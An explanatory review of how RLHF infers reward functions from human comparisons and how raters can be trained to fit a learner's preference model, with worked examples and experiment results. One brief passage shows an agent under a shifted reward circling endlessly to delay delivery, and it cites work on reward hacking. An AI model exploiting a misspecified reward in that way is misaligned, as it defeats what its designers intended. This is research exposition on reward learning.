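# Changing how people give preferences so that they fit the learner's model

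## How a learner reads comparisons, and the choice between changing the model and changing the rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments instead of a goal written by a programmer. In its most common form, a person looks at two samples of behaviour and says which is better. A program uses many such choices to infer a reward function, a rule that scores how good each step of behaviour is. Engineers then train the system to collect as much of that reward as it can. They have used RLHF on simulated robots, game-playing agents and the language models behind chat products.

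The program needs an assumption about how people choose in order to infer a reward function from their choices. Two people who want the same thing can answer the same question differently, because one judges what happened in a clip and the other judges where it was heading. If the assumption is wrong, the program can infer the wrong reward function even when every rater (the person who does the comparing) was careful and honest. A designer who finds such a mismatch can look for a better assumption, or keep the current one and change what raters see, what they learn beforehand and what question they answer, so that their choices fit it.

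### From choices to a reward function

Most later work follows the pattern that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set for simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". Each clip shows a trajectory segment: a short stretch of behaviour made up of the states the agent passes through and the actions it takes,

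$$\sigma = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n).$$

The reward function $r$ assigns a number $r_t$ to the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The method assumes that the rater has such a function in mind, at least implicitly. The learner estimates this function, as $\hat r$, from the rater's choices alone.

A preference model links the two. It is a rule that turns a reward function into the probability of each choice, and nearly everyone uses a logistic rule:

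$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}.$$

Here $f(\sigma)$ is a score for the whole segment, which the program computes from $r$. The rater's probability of choosing each segment depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either segment. The probability of choosing the better segment is 0.73 with a gap of 1, 0.88 with a gap of 2 and 0.98 with a gap of 4. Under this rule, raters sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the scores are close. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the general form in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. They also added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors however wide the gap.

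The learner then looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)} \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\big],$$

where $\mu = (1, 0)$ if the rater chose the first segment, $(0, 1)$ if the rater chose the second and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. For a clear choice the penalty is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater did. If the model gave that choice 0.88, the penalty is 0.13. If it gave the choice 0.12, the penalty is 2.1, and the learner will shift its reward estimates to bring that down.

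Neither formula settles how to compute the score $f$.

### Three ways to score a segment

The usual score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t.$$

Christiano and colleagues used this assumption, and *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from segment comparisons, still describes it as the one behind most existing work. Its weakness is that it ignores everything outside the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it with a car that escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because the scrape is penalised and the coming crash would happen after the clip ends, but they suspect that most readers would choose the second car.

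Their alternative needs two more quantities. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect on average from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same total when the agent first takes action $a$ and behaves optimally after that. The regret of a segment adds up how much each action gave away:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

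A segment made only of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes the regret positive. Lower regret is better, so the regret model scores each segment by the negative of its regret.

The change in expected return looks at results instead of decisions. It takes the reward within the segment, adds the value of where the segment ends and subtracts the value of where it began:

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0).$$

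When nothing in the environment is random, the change in expected return, $\Delta(\sigma)$, is the negative of regret. Each action then leads to one known next state, so $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the regret formula cancels the values of all the intermediate states and leaves $V^*(s_0) - \sum r_t - V^*(s_n)$, which is $-\Delta(\sigma)$. The two models therefore assign the same probability to every choice. This also requires the change in expected return to be computed with $V^*$, the value of optimal behaviour, because regret is defined by it. A change computed from another estimate of future return would generally not equal the negative of regret.

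Judging decisions and judging outcomes can lead to different preferences when chance is involved. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of one in a thousand. Buying loses 0.9 on average, so a segment in which someone buys a ticket has a regret of 0.9 whether or not the ticket wins. If it wins, the change in expected return is +99. A rater who judges decisions will still lean towards a segment in which nobody buys a ticket, while a rater who judges outcomes will nearly always pick the segment with the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can give either kind of judgment, and that training or the interface can influence which one they give.

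### One choice, two readings

In a small example delivery task, a vehicle loses 1 for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. These rewards match an illustration in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), the main experimental work on changing raters instead of models. Suppose the vehicle starts 5 moves from the goal, no coins lie on the shortest routes there, and no detour for coins would increase its total reward. Each square's value is then 50 minus its distance from the goal, so the starting square is worth 45.

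In segment A the vehicle makes 3 moves, picks up 2 coins and ends 6 moves from the goal, one further away than it began. Its partial return is $-3 + 2 = -1$. The square where it ends is worth 44, so its regret is $45 - (-1 + 44) = 2$. In segment B the vehicle makes 3 moves straight toward the goal, picks up no coins and ends 2 moves away. Its partial return is $-3$. The square where it ends is worth 48, so its regret is $45 - (-3 + 48) = 0$.

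| Quantity | Segment A | Segment B | Probability that the rater chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Change in expected return | −2 | 0 | 0.12 |

Now suppose raters follow regret and choose B 88 times in 100, but the learner assumes partial return and has to estimate three rewards: one for a move, one for a coin and one for the goal. Both segments contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so only the coins in A can account for the preference for B. If a coin is worth $c$, the partial-return model gives B a probability of $1/(1 + e^{2c})$, which equals 0.88 when $c = -1$. The learner therefore estimates a coin's reward as $-1$ when it is actually $+1$, and an agent trained on that estimate will avoid coins that it should collect. Another thousand answers to the same question would only make the learner more confident in the wrong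 estimate.

A learner that assumes regret interprets the same answers correctly. If $m$ is the penalty for each move, the answers imply that $4m - 2c = 2$. One pair of segments cannot determine both numbers, but the true values ($m = 1$, $c = 1$) satisfy the equation, and other pairs can narrow the possibilities. But if raters instead follow partial return and choose A, a learner that assumes regret will mistake the detour for a good decision and overestimate the value of coins.

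Real learners usually have more than three numbers to adjust, and can attach reward to particular places or actions. If raters follow regret, such a learner can fit their choices by rewarding each move that brings the vehicle closer to the goal. According to Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, it has then learned an approximation of the optimal advantage, not the reward. An action's optimal advantage is minus its regret. This approximation can still produce decent behaviour, which helps to explain why the partial return model has worked as well as it has.

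### Fitting the model to people

The obvious remedy is to find out how people choose and give the learner a model that matches. The regret model was a step in that direction, since it fit the choices of untrained raters better than the partial return model did. But Knox and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that it assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, and that this assumption will hold less well when raters have less expertise.

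Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, address raters who have mistaken beliefs about the environment. Suppose a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The rater will favour a segment that heads left. A learner that assumes regret, and knows that the grid does not wrap, can fit this preference only by placing a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by its bootstrapped return, $\sum r_t + V(s_n)$, where $V$ is the future return the rater expects, rightly or wrongly. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ together, so the mistaken belief affects $V$ and not $r$. They support this with a proof and computational experiments, and find that the model recovers a suitable reward function even from raters who follow partial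 return.

If that robustness holds with real raters, there is less need to change how they answer, but the learner must estimate a second unknown function from the same comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left this model for future work, so their experiments do not compare it with changing the rater. *SP3O* looks for a simpler compromise, a model between partial return and regret that takes some account of future value but assumes raters know less about the environment than regret requires.

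A designer can also avoid much of the problem by changing the samples that people compare. If both samples start in the same state and run until the task is over, nothing remains to anticipate, so the end value is zero. The start value cancels, and partial return and change in expected return agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories instead of segments, partly to keep its simulated preference labels close to how people judge. The paper acknowledges that this makes it harder for the learner to work out which steps in a long trajectory led to the preference.

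### Bringing people to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take what they call a prescriptive approach. They pick a target preference model and try to get raters to follow it. They say they aim to leave the rater's reward function as it is and change only how the rater turns it into a choice. In the delivery task, a coin should still be worth 1 to the rater, whichever quantity the rater uses to compare A with B. They measure success by conformance, which is how well the choices agree with the target model.

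The first of their two reasons for working on the rater is that no descriptive model fully matches how people choose. People differ from each other, and their choices depend on many things that no tractable formula will include. Work on the rater can shrink the remaining gap, so a designer can combine the two remedies by starting with the model that describes people best and then training people to fit it more closely.

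The other reason to change the rater is that even a model that described human choice perfectly might be awkward to learn with. To use partial return, a program only has to add up its current reward estimates. To use regret, it needs the value of optimal behaviour, which depends on the reward function it is still estimating, so it must compute or approximate a new solution each time the estimate changes. Knox lists this as the main downside of regret in the lecture slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*. A designer might therefore want raters to follow partial return to simplify the computation, even though they tend to answer differently.

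Researchers can also try to move people towards the regret model. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues asked the normative question of which model we would want people to use if we could choose one by how informative their preferences would be. Their proofs favour regret. Getting people to use that model is a natural next step, and both Knox's slides and the 2023 paper call for methods to do it.

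Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a more ambitious version of the idea, which is to collect several sets of preferences, each under a different target model. In the lottery case, judgments by partial return show that winning beats losing, and judgments by regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner with both sets has more information than a learner with only one. This works only if raters can switch between ways of judging on request.

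The means available all act on elicitation, that is, on everything that surrounds the request for a preference:

- Display. The interface shows a computed quantity, such as each segment's regret, beside the clips. Somebody has to know the true reward function to compute it, so this serves as a test of what is possible and not as a way to collect real data.
- Training. Raters learn what the target quantity is, work through examples and practise with feedback before they start.
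- The question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" points towards partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" towards regret.
- Guidelines. Written instructions tell raters what to count as better and how to settle conflicts between criteria. A rubric does this as a list of separate criteria, often with weights or scores.
- Incentives. Pay or bonuses depend on how raters answer, for instance on whether they agree with a reference answer.

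Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the first three.

The modern method has included guidelines for raters from the start. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, which amounts to telling them to leave out $V^*(s_n)$, the value of the state where the clip ends. For the Atari games, they added that raters should not care how the agent had got into its situation or whether it had more lives left. These are instructions to follow partial return, given years before anyone used the phrase "target preference model".

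The raters did not follow their instructions exactly. In the driving game Enduro, where the agent should pass other cars, they tended to reward any progress towards passing one. This helped the agent do better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's real score, which rarely passed cars through random exploration. For the simulated robot Ant, the written guide put standing upright first and speed second. Human feedback then outperformed artificial labels computed from the true reward, apparently because the emphasis on posture gave the robot useful hints early on. Each human result comes from a single training run, so neither measurement is strong evidence. But the Ant guide specified what raters should value, which a lesson in computing regret would not do.

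### When a whole response is one step

That difference matters most for language models, which account for much of the commercial use of RLHF. The rater usually sees one prompt $x$ and two complete responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The standard method treats each response as a one-step segment and ignores anything that comes after it.

Under those conditions the three quantities nearly merge. The partial return of a response is its own reward, $r(x,y)$. Its regret is the reward of the best possible response to that prompt minus its own reward:

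$$\text{regret}(x,y) = \max_{y'} r(x,y') - r(x,y).$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the first term is the same for both and cancels in the comparison. The change in expected return adds an end value of zero and subtracts a start value that cancels too. All three models give

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Training a rater to use regret instead of partial return would then make no difference to the choices.

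Reward and advantage merge here because each reply is treated as a single step. A conversation has many turns, and a clarifying question may look worse on its own but lead to a better answer two turns later. In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues object that developers count only the immediate reward without explaining why, although chat is plainly sequential. They point out that the same code makes better sense if the learned numbers stand for advantage, which already takes the rest of the conversation into account. Reward and advantage also differ when raters judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partial chain of reasoning by imagining how it will probably end, and that their preference can reverse if they expect it to go wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also expect their methods to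 be most useful for language models when tasks run over many steps.

For ordinary comparisons of single responses, conformance has to mean instead that raters apply the developer's criteria, and apply them in the same way as each other. Guidelines and rubrics are the main tools for this. In the delivery task, the experimenters could teach every subject what a coin was worth and then vary only the rule for comparing segments. Guidelines and rubrics don't allow that clean separation. For example, a guideline that ranks accuracy above a friendly tone changes how raters answer by changing what they count as good.

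## Theory: what a mismatch costs and what a perfect match still leaves open

Changing how raters choose takes time and money, so a designer needs to know how much harm a mismatch does. Most theorems on this come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person act and infers a reward function from the actions. These theorems concern demonstrations, so they carry over to comparisons only by analogy. But both problems involve an unknown reward function, a rule that turns it into behaviour and a learner that may assume the wrong rule. Some of the conclusions are also easy to check directly for comparisons.

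### How much harm a wrong model does

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the assumed human model can produce a large error in the learned reward. They measured the model error with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the reward error as the squared distance between the true reward parameters $\theta^*$ and the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that the learner infers.

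In the worst case, a small mismatch between a person and the assumed model can cause a large error in the learned reward. Suppose actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who stays within that tolerance of the assumed model, but whose reward parameters the learner gets wrong by more than half the largest possible squared distance. This person favors exactly the recorded actions too strongly. Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen much in practice, because real biases are unlikely to line up with a data set that way. The construction also needs a continuous range of actions, so that a spike in probability can be narrow enough to barely affect the divergence from the assumed model. It therefore doesn't apply directly to a rater who compares two clips and has only a few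 possible answers.

Their other theorem is more encouraging, but it needs an assumption. The logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $\kappa > 0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{\kappa}\, D,$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts under the true reward, over the states that the person visits. If $\kappa$ stays the same, halving $D$ halves the limit on the expected error. It doesn't matter whether the designer halves it by improving the model or by getting people to act more like the model.

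Hong and colleagues tested both directions with data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then mixed its behaviour with that of a near-optimal player. In one experiment they moved the learner's model from the near-optimal player towards the imitation of the humans. In the other they kept the model fixed and moved the simulated person towards the near-optimal player. In both, the reward error was smaller when the divergence was smaller. The second experiment in effect simulates successful training, provided that training moves people smoothly towards the model and gives them no new biases.

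The theorem guarantees less than these results suggest. Hong and colleagues show that if a person misjudges how the environment responds to actions, $D$ is at most proportional to the misjudgment. But in their own test grid, which has five actions, a goal worth 3 and a discount factor of 0.98 (each later step counts 2% less than the one before), the constant of proportionality is at least 75,000, so the bound rules out very little.

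The concavity assumption can also fail. The paper's counterexample is a small grid where going up is the best move when a reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between. This happens because the value of optimal behaviour is a maximum over several plans, and which plan is best depends on the parameter. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the choice of target. Partial return is a plain sum, so if rewards are linear in the parameters, the logistic rule gives a log-probability that never curves upwards. Regret includes $V^*$, the value of optimal behaviour, so its log-probability can curve upwards. When it does, the theorem puts no limit on the harm from raters who only partly conform.

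Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed unlimited data and asked which modelling errors leave the agent's decisions intact. Under the weaker of their two standards, the learned reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under the stricter standard, it must rank all policies in the same order. Of the models they studied, the one that allows the most error is Boltzmann rationality, the counterpart of the logistic rule for actions, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. A learner that assumes this model finds the right optimal policies as long as people's most probable actions are the optimal ones, whatever the other probabilities are. It gets the full ranking right only if its sole mistake is about how noisy people are. Assuming perfectly optimal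 behaviour allows no error.

The tolerance for noise holds for comparisons too. If raters are more consistent than the logistic rule assumes, as if every difference in reward were doubled, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, and an agent trained on them behaves the same as one trained on the true rewards. So training for raters has to get them to compare the right quantity, but it doesn't have to produce a particular error rate, as long as it doesn't eliminate errors altogether.

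None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment responds to actions. This is a problem for teaching raters to use regret, because even those who learn the definition perfectly can mislead the learner if they misjudge where an action leads. However, the result concerns only exact agreement. Skalse and Abate expect small errors of this kind to leave the optimal policies similar, which would fit what Hong and colleagues found. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how much such errors matter.

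### Asking people to teach

All of this assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead modelled the person and the robot as partners in a game, where both receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. They proved that behaving like an expert, which is what the standard method assumes, is not always the person's best strategy.

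In their example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a larger batch. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects an expert would infer that staples are probably worth much more than paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

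Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn reward functions and found that robots learned more from demonstrations that aimed to teach than from expert ones. They acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow the optimal joint strategy, but suggest that computing it may help train people to teach better.

This supports asking people to adapt to the learner, but it isn't quite an argument for conforming to the learner's model. The robot in the example assumes an expert, and the person does best by departing from that assumption. Similarly, a rater who wants to teach might give answers that the target preference model doesn't predict. Some theorists also treat influence over the learning process as a fault in its own right.

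A designer could respond by building a learner that expects people to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when that expectation is wrong. In the paper's illustration, a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who doesn't mind the grass and only wants to get somewhere is as likely to take the pavement as to cross the lawn, but someone who wants to show the robot that grass is fine will always cross it. A robot that expects teaching therefore treats a walk along the pavement as strong evidence that grass is off limits, and it will be wrong if the person just happened to go that way. A robot that doesn't expect teaching draws a weaker conclusion.

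They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that wrongly expects teaching does no better than a robot that is taught without expecting it. When nobody is teaching, a robot that expects no teaching does at least as well as any other, because its assumption is correct. With a teacher, that same robot does at least as well as it did without one, because they define teaching as behaviour that improves its results.

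Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles that were either safe or costly. Some earned money only for their own moves, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. The robot that expected teaching was least accurate when people were not teaching. It did slightly worse than the other robot even when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model described only 70% of the people trying to teach better than the ordinary model did, which explains only part of the shortfall.

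For a designer who trains raters, this is a reason to keep a preference model that still works reasonably well when the training fails for some of them. Switching the learner to a model that only successfully trained raters follow is riskier. Milli and Dragan suggest working on the human side, by building robots that are simpler and easier to teach.

Giving the robot a more accurate model of the participants didn't help either, and the paper gives a small example of how a better model can even make things worse. Suppose each person holds one of two values, A or B, and the learner initially considers both equally likely. Three people hold A and six hold B, and each gives one answer. One A-holder and two B-holders answer "maybe", and all the other answers reveal the person's value. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group answers "maybe", so after that answer it still assigns each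 value a probability of 1/2. A worse model wrongly predicts that two thirds of B-holders answer "maybe", so it assigns B a probability of 2/3. Because two of the three people who answered "maybe" do hold B, the worse model gives the nine true values a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125.

Conformance measures how well a model predicts choices, so higher conformance alone doesn't prove that the learned reward is better. Researchers have to measure the reward's quality separately.

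### What perfect conformance leaves open

Raters can follow the target model exactly and still not provide enough information to recover the reward. Take partial return, and add a constant $c$ to the reward for every step. For a segment of $n$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} (r_t + c) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + nc.$$

If both segments have $n$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises both scores by $nc$ and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The probability of each choice and the loss are therefore unchanged too, however many comparisons the designer collects. Hong and colleagues' theorem does not help here, because the log-probability is flat in the direction of the shift, so no $\kappa$ above zero exists. They set such ambiguities aside by assuming that the data determine a unique reward.

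The shift can change what the agent does. In the delivery task, a vehicle that starts 5 moves from the goal should drive straight there, for a total of 45. With $c = 2$, each move adds 1 to the total instead of subtracting 1. Driving straight there now earns 55, but circling for 100 moves first earns 155. Without a time limit, the vehicle can always earn more by delaying the delivery.

In tasks that never end, the same shift is harmless, because with discounting it adds the same amount to every policy's value. Skalse and Abate work in that setting, so they count constant shifts among the changes that preserve the ranking of policies.

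Pairs in which one segment ends early can remove the ambiguity. If the segments have $n$ and $m$ steps, the shift changes the gap between their partial returns by $(n - m)c$. Suppose two vehicles start from the same square next to the goal, and one drives straight in while the other takes a three-move detour. Their partial returns are 49 and 47, so raters choose the direct route 88% of the time. After the shift the returns are 51 and 53, and the model predicts that raters would choose the direct route 12% of the time, so the learner can reject the shifted reward. This works only if the program fixes the reward at 0 once the task is over. If it pads the shorter segment with extra steps that also earn the constant, the ambiguity returns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had this problem in one of their experiments and found that extra pairs helped.

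The shift changes regret, because heading straight for the goal becomes a mistake once each move earns 1. A learner that assumes regret would therefore predict different choices. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons, covering every pair of segments, identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also proved that partial return can fail to do so when tasks can vary in length, when segments are only one step long, or when raters make no errors. This is a strong reason to choose regret as the target, but the proof assumes that the learner can compute regret exactly and that raters follow it.

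### When mistakes are informative

Raters who make no errors can be a problem, because under the logistic rule the learner infers the size of the gap between two segments from how often raters err. If raters choose the better segment with probability $p$, the gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If they choose it every time, however large the gap, the learner finds out only which segment is better.

Knowing only how a rater orders outcomes may not be enough to choose the best action. Suppose outcome A is worth 0, C is worth 10, and B is worth either 1 or 9. An error-free rater prefers C to B and B to A in either case. But an agent choosing between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 5 on average, should toss the coin if B is worth 1 and take B if it is worth 9. Raters who follow the logistic rule would reveal the difference, because they would choose B over A 73% of the time if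 B is worth 1 and almost always if it is worth 9. Longer segments can recover some of this information from error-free raters. For example, their choice between getting B twice and getting A and then C shows whether B is worth more than 5.

A training programme that eliminated every error would therefore lose information if its target were partial return. It would lose less if the target were regret. Only optimal segments have a regret of 0, so the learner can identify them even from error-free choices, and Knox and colleagues' proof holds with or without errors. If a rater slips 10% of the time regardless of the gap, however, those errors don't help the learner infer the gap's size.

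Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, extended the point to systematic biases. They simulated people who, for example, plan only a few steps ahead, overestimate their control over chance or expect things to go well, and gave the learner the correct model of each bias. In small random environments, every bias they tried except a distorted perception of gains and losses could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, given the right strength and enough data. They also proved that, in some cases, a noisy or biased person's behaviour reveals the reward completely even though a rational person's would reveal nothing about it.

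In one of their simulations, the learner had to work out how much a driver in traffic cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other cars however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough. The learner gained 0.696 nats (a unit of information) from the short-sighted drivers and 0.004 nats from the others. It needed about 1.39 nats to be certain which of four reward functions was correct.

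These gains depend on having the right model. When the learner treated biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than one that assumed only noise.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. Partial return is short-sighted in a similar way, so a target preference model can be useful without describing good judgment. But Chan and colleagues also think it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally, which favours changing the learner's model to fit people. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulations, and they call for studies with real people.

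### What each kind of judgment adds

The lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 100 one time in a thousand shows what a learner could gain from collecting judgments under two target models.

| Segment | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | 99 | 0.9 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −1 | 0.9 |
| Doesn't buy a ticket | 0 | 0 |

Raters who follow partial return prefer winning to not buying, and not buying to losing. The learner can infer from this that the prize is valuable and that the ticket costs something, but it can't infer whether the ticket is worth buying unless it already has the odds.

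Raters who follow regret choose not buying over buying 71% of the time, whether or not the ticket wins, which is enough to learn that not buying is better. But they choose at random between a winning ticket and a losing one, so the learner can't distinguish a ticket that costs 1 and occasionally pays 100 from a fee of 0.9 with no prize. Skalse and Abate call this kind of difference *S'*-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average, so the best policy stays the same as long as the odds do.

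If the odds improve to one in 50, a ticket returns 2 on average and the agent should buy it. A learner that has only regret judgments from the old lottery cannot work this out. A learner with partial-return judgments can, if someone gives it the new odds. A learner with both kinds of judgment could also infer the original odds. If a ticket costs 1, the prize is 100 and buying loses 0.9 on average, the chance of winning $q$ must satisfy $1 - 100q = 0.9$, so $q$ is one in a thousand. In practice, raters would almost never make an error when comparing outcomes whose returns differ by 99, so the learner would have to estimate the prize from comparisons with other large rewards.

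The learner also has to interpret each answer as the kind of judgment the rater made. If the designer asks for regret and a rater picks the winning ticket because it won, the learner will treat that choice as evidence that buying tickets is a good decision.

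## Experiments that show raters the reward, the regret or the outcome

Raters can't judge a segment by its regret if they don't know how to calculate it. The most direct remedy is to calculate it for them and show it beside the clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran this experiment as a proof of concept, to see how much people's choices change when they have all the information they need to follow the target preference model.

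### The delivery task

Most of their experiments use one task. A van drives around a grid of streets, one square at a time, and earns or loses points:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the task | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which ends the task | −50 |
| Driving on white road, per move | −1 |
| Driving on brick, per move | −2 |
| Coin on the square | +1 |
| Roadblock on the square | −1 |

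The rewards for a move add up, so a move onto white road with a coin earns 0 and a move onto brick with a coin earns −1. Coins stay in place after the van passes, but the van can't increase its total reward by driving back and forth over one, because a coin at best cancels the penalty for the road. A van that drives into a house or off the map stays where it is and incurs the penalty for the square it is on.

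Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can calculate the regret of a segment only if they know what the participant values, so they first taught everyone the rewards. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each introduced one or two rules. They then compared pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. The learning program never received the rewards and had to infer them from the participants' choices. The researchers designed the task so that bad driving is easy to recognise but the best route is hard to find from most squares, so even a careful participant will sometimes misjudge regret.

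After the comparisons, participants took a short test on the rules. In the display experiment the maximum was 7 points, and the researchers excluded everyone who scored below 4.5, a cutoff they chose by looking at the distribution of scores. They also excluded anyone who had ever preferred a segment that ended at a sheep to one that didn't. They later lost the record of how many people these filters removed. Similar filters in two later experiments removed 19 of 49 people and 33 of 60. The results therefore describe people who understood the task, and there may be few such people among raters hired in bulk.

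### How they measured the effect

The first measure is the cross-entropy loss that a learner minimises, calculated with the true rewards instead of estimated ones. A lower loss means that the target preference model predicts people's choices better. A model that gives every choice a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69. Before they compare groups, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues multiply the rewards by whichever positive constant gives the lowest loss. This changes only how consistent the model predicts people will be.

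Noiseless accuracy is a simpler measure, the share of choices that match those the target model would make without error. It counts all mismatches equally, unlike the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes some much more than others.

Both of these measure conformance. The third measure tests the learned reward itself. The researchers split the choices at random into training sets of equal size, infer a reward function from each set and compute the best policy for it. They then score that policy $\pi$ in the real task:

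$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{V^{\pi} - V^{\text{random}}}{V^{*} - V^{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the average true reward that the policy collects from a random starting square, $V^{\text{random}}$ is the average for a van that moves at random, and $V^{*}$ is the best possible average. If random driving averaged −20 and the best driving 40, a policy that averaged 35 would score 0.92. Any score above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. The researchers repeat the split ten times, and the near-optimal share is the percentage of all training sets that lead to a near-optimal policy. They vary the size of the training sets to see how many comparisons the learner needs.

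### Printing the score or the regret

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. While comparing segments, 39 of them saw each segment's partial return, labeled "score". Another 43 saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost", along with the two totals it was calculated from: the best possible score from the start, and the best possible score given the moves so far. For the segment in the earlier example that collects two coins but ends further from the goal, the totals would be 45 and 43, so the opportunity cost would be 2. A control group of 42 saw only the clips. Each person answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs, and nobody told them to use the numbers.

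| Number on screen | Noiseless accuracy with the number | Control group, same target model |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 75.3% | 48.6% |
| Regret | 75.8% | 55.9% |

The cross-entropy loss also fell for both targets, and all four differences were statistically significant. The tests overstate the certainty because they treat every choice as an independent observation, although each participant made dozens. Still, gaps of 27 and 20 points between groups of about 40 people are unlikely to be due to chance.

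During practice, everyone in the experiment, including the control group, saw the score and the opportunity cost of their own driving, with an explanation of each. The difference between the groups therefore comes from having the number on screen when they chose. People who had never heard of opportunity cost might make less use of the number.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that each preference model best predicted the people who had seen the quantity that model uses. If the numbers had helped only by reminding people what coins and roadblocks were worth, seeing either the partial return or the regret should have made people more predictable under both models. Among those who saw the partial return, the value of the square where a segment ended had much less influence on the choice, as we would expect if they had stopped looking ahead.

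About a quarter of the choices still went against the number on the screen, even though raters needed no arithmetic to follow it. A designer who adopts the target model for its convenient mathematics has to expect this much disagreement even when the calculation is done for the raters.

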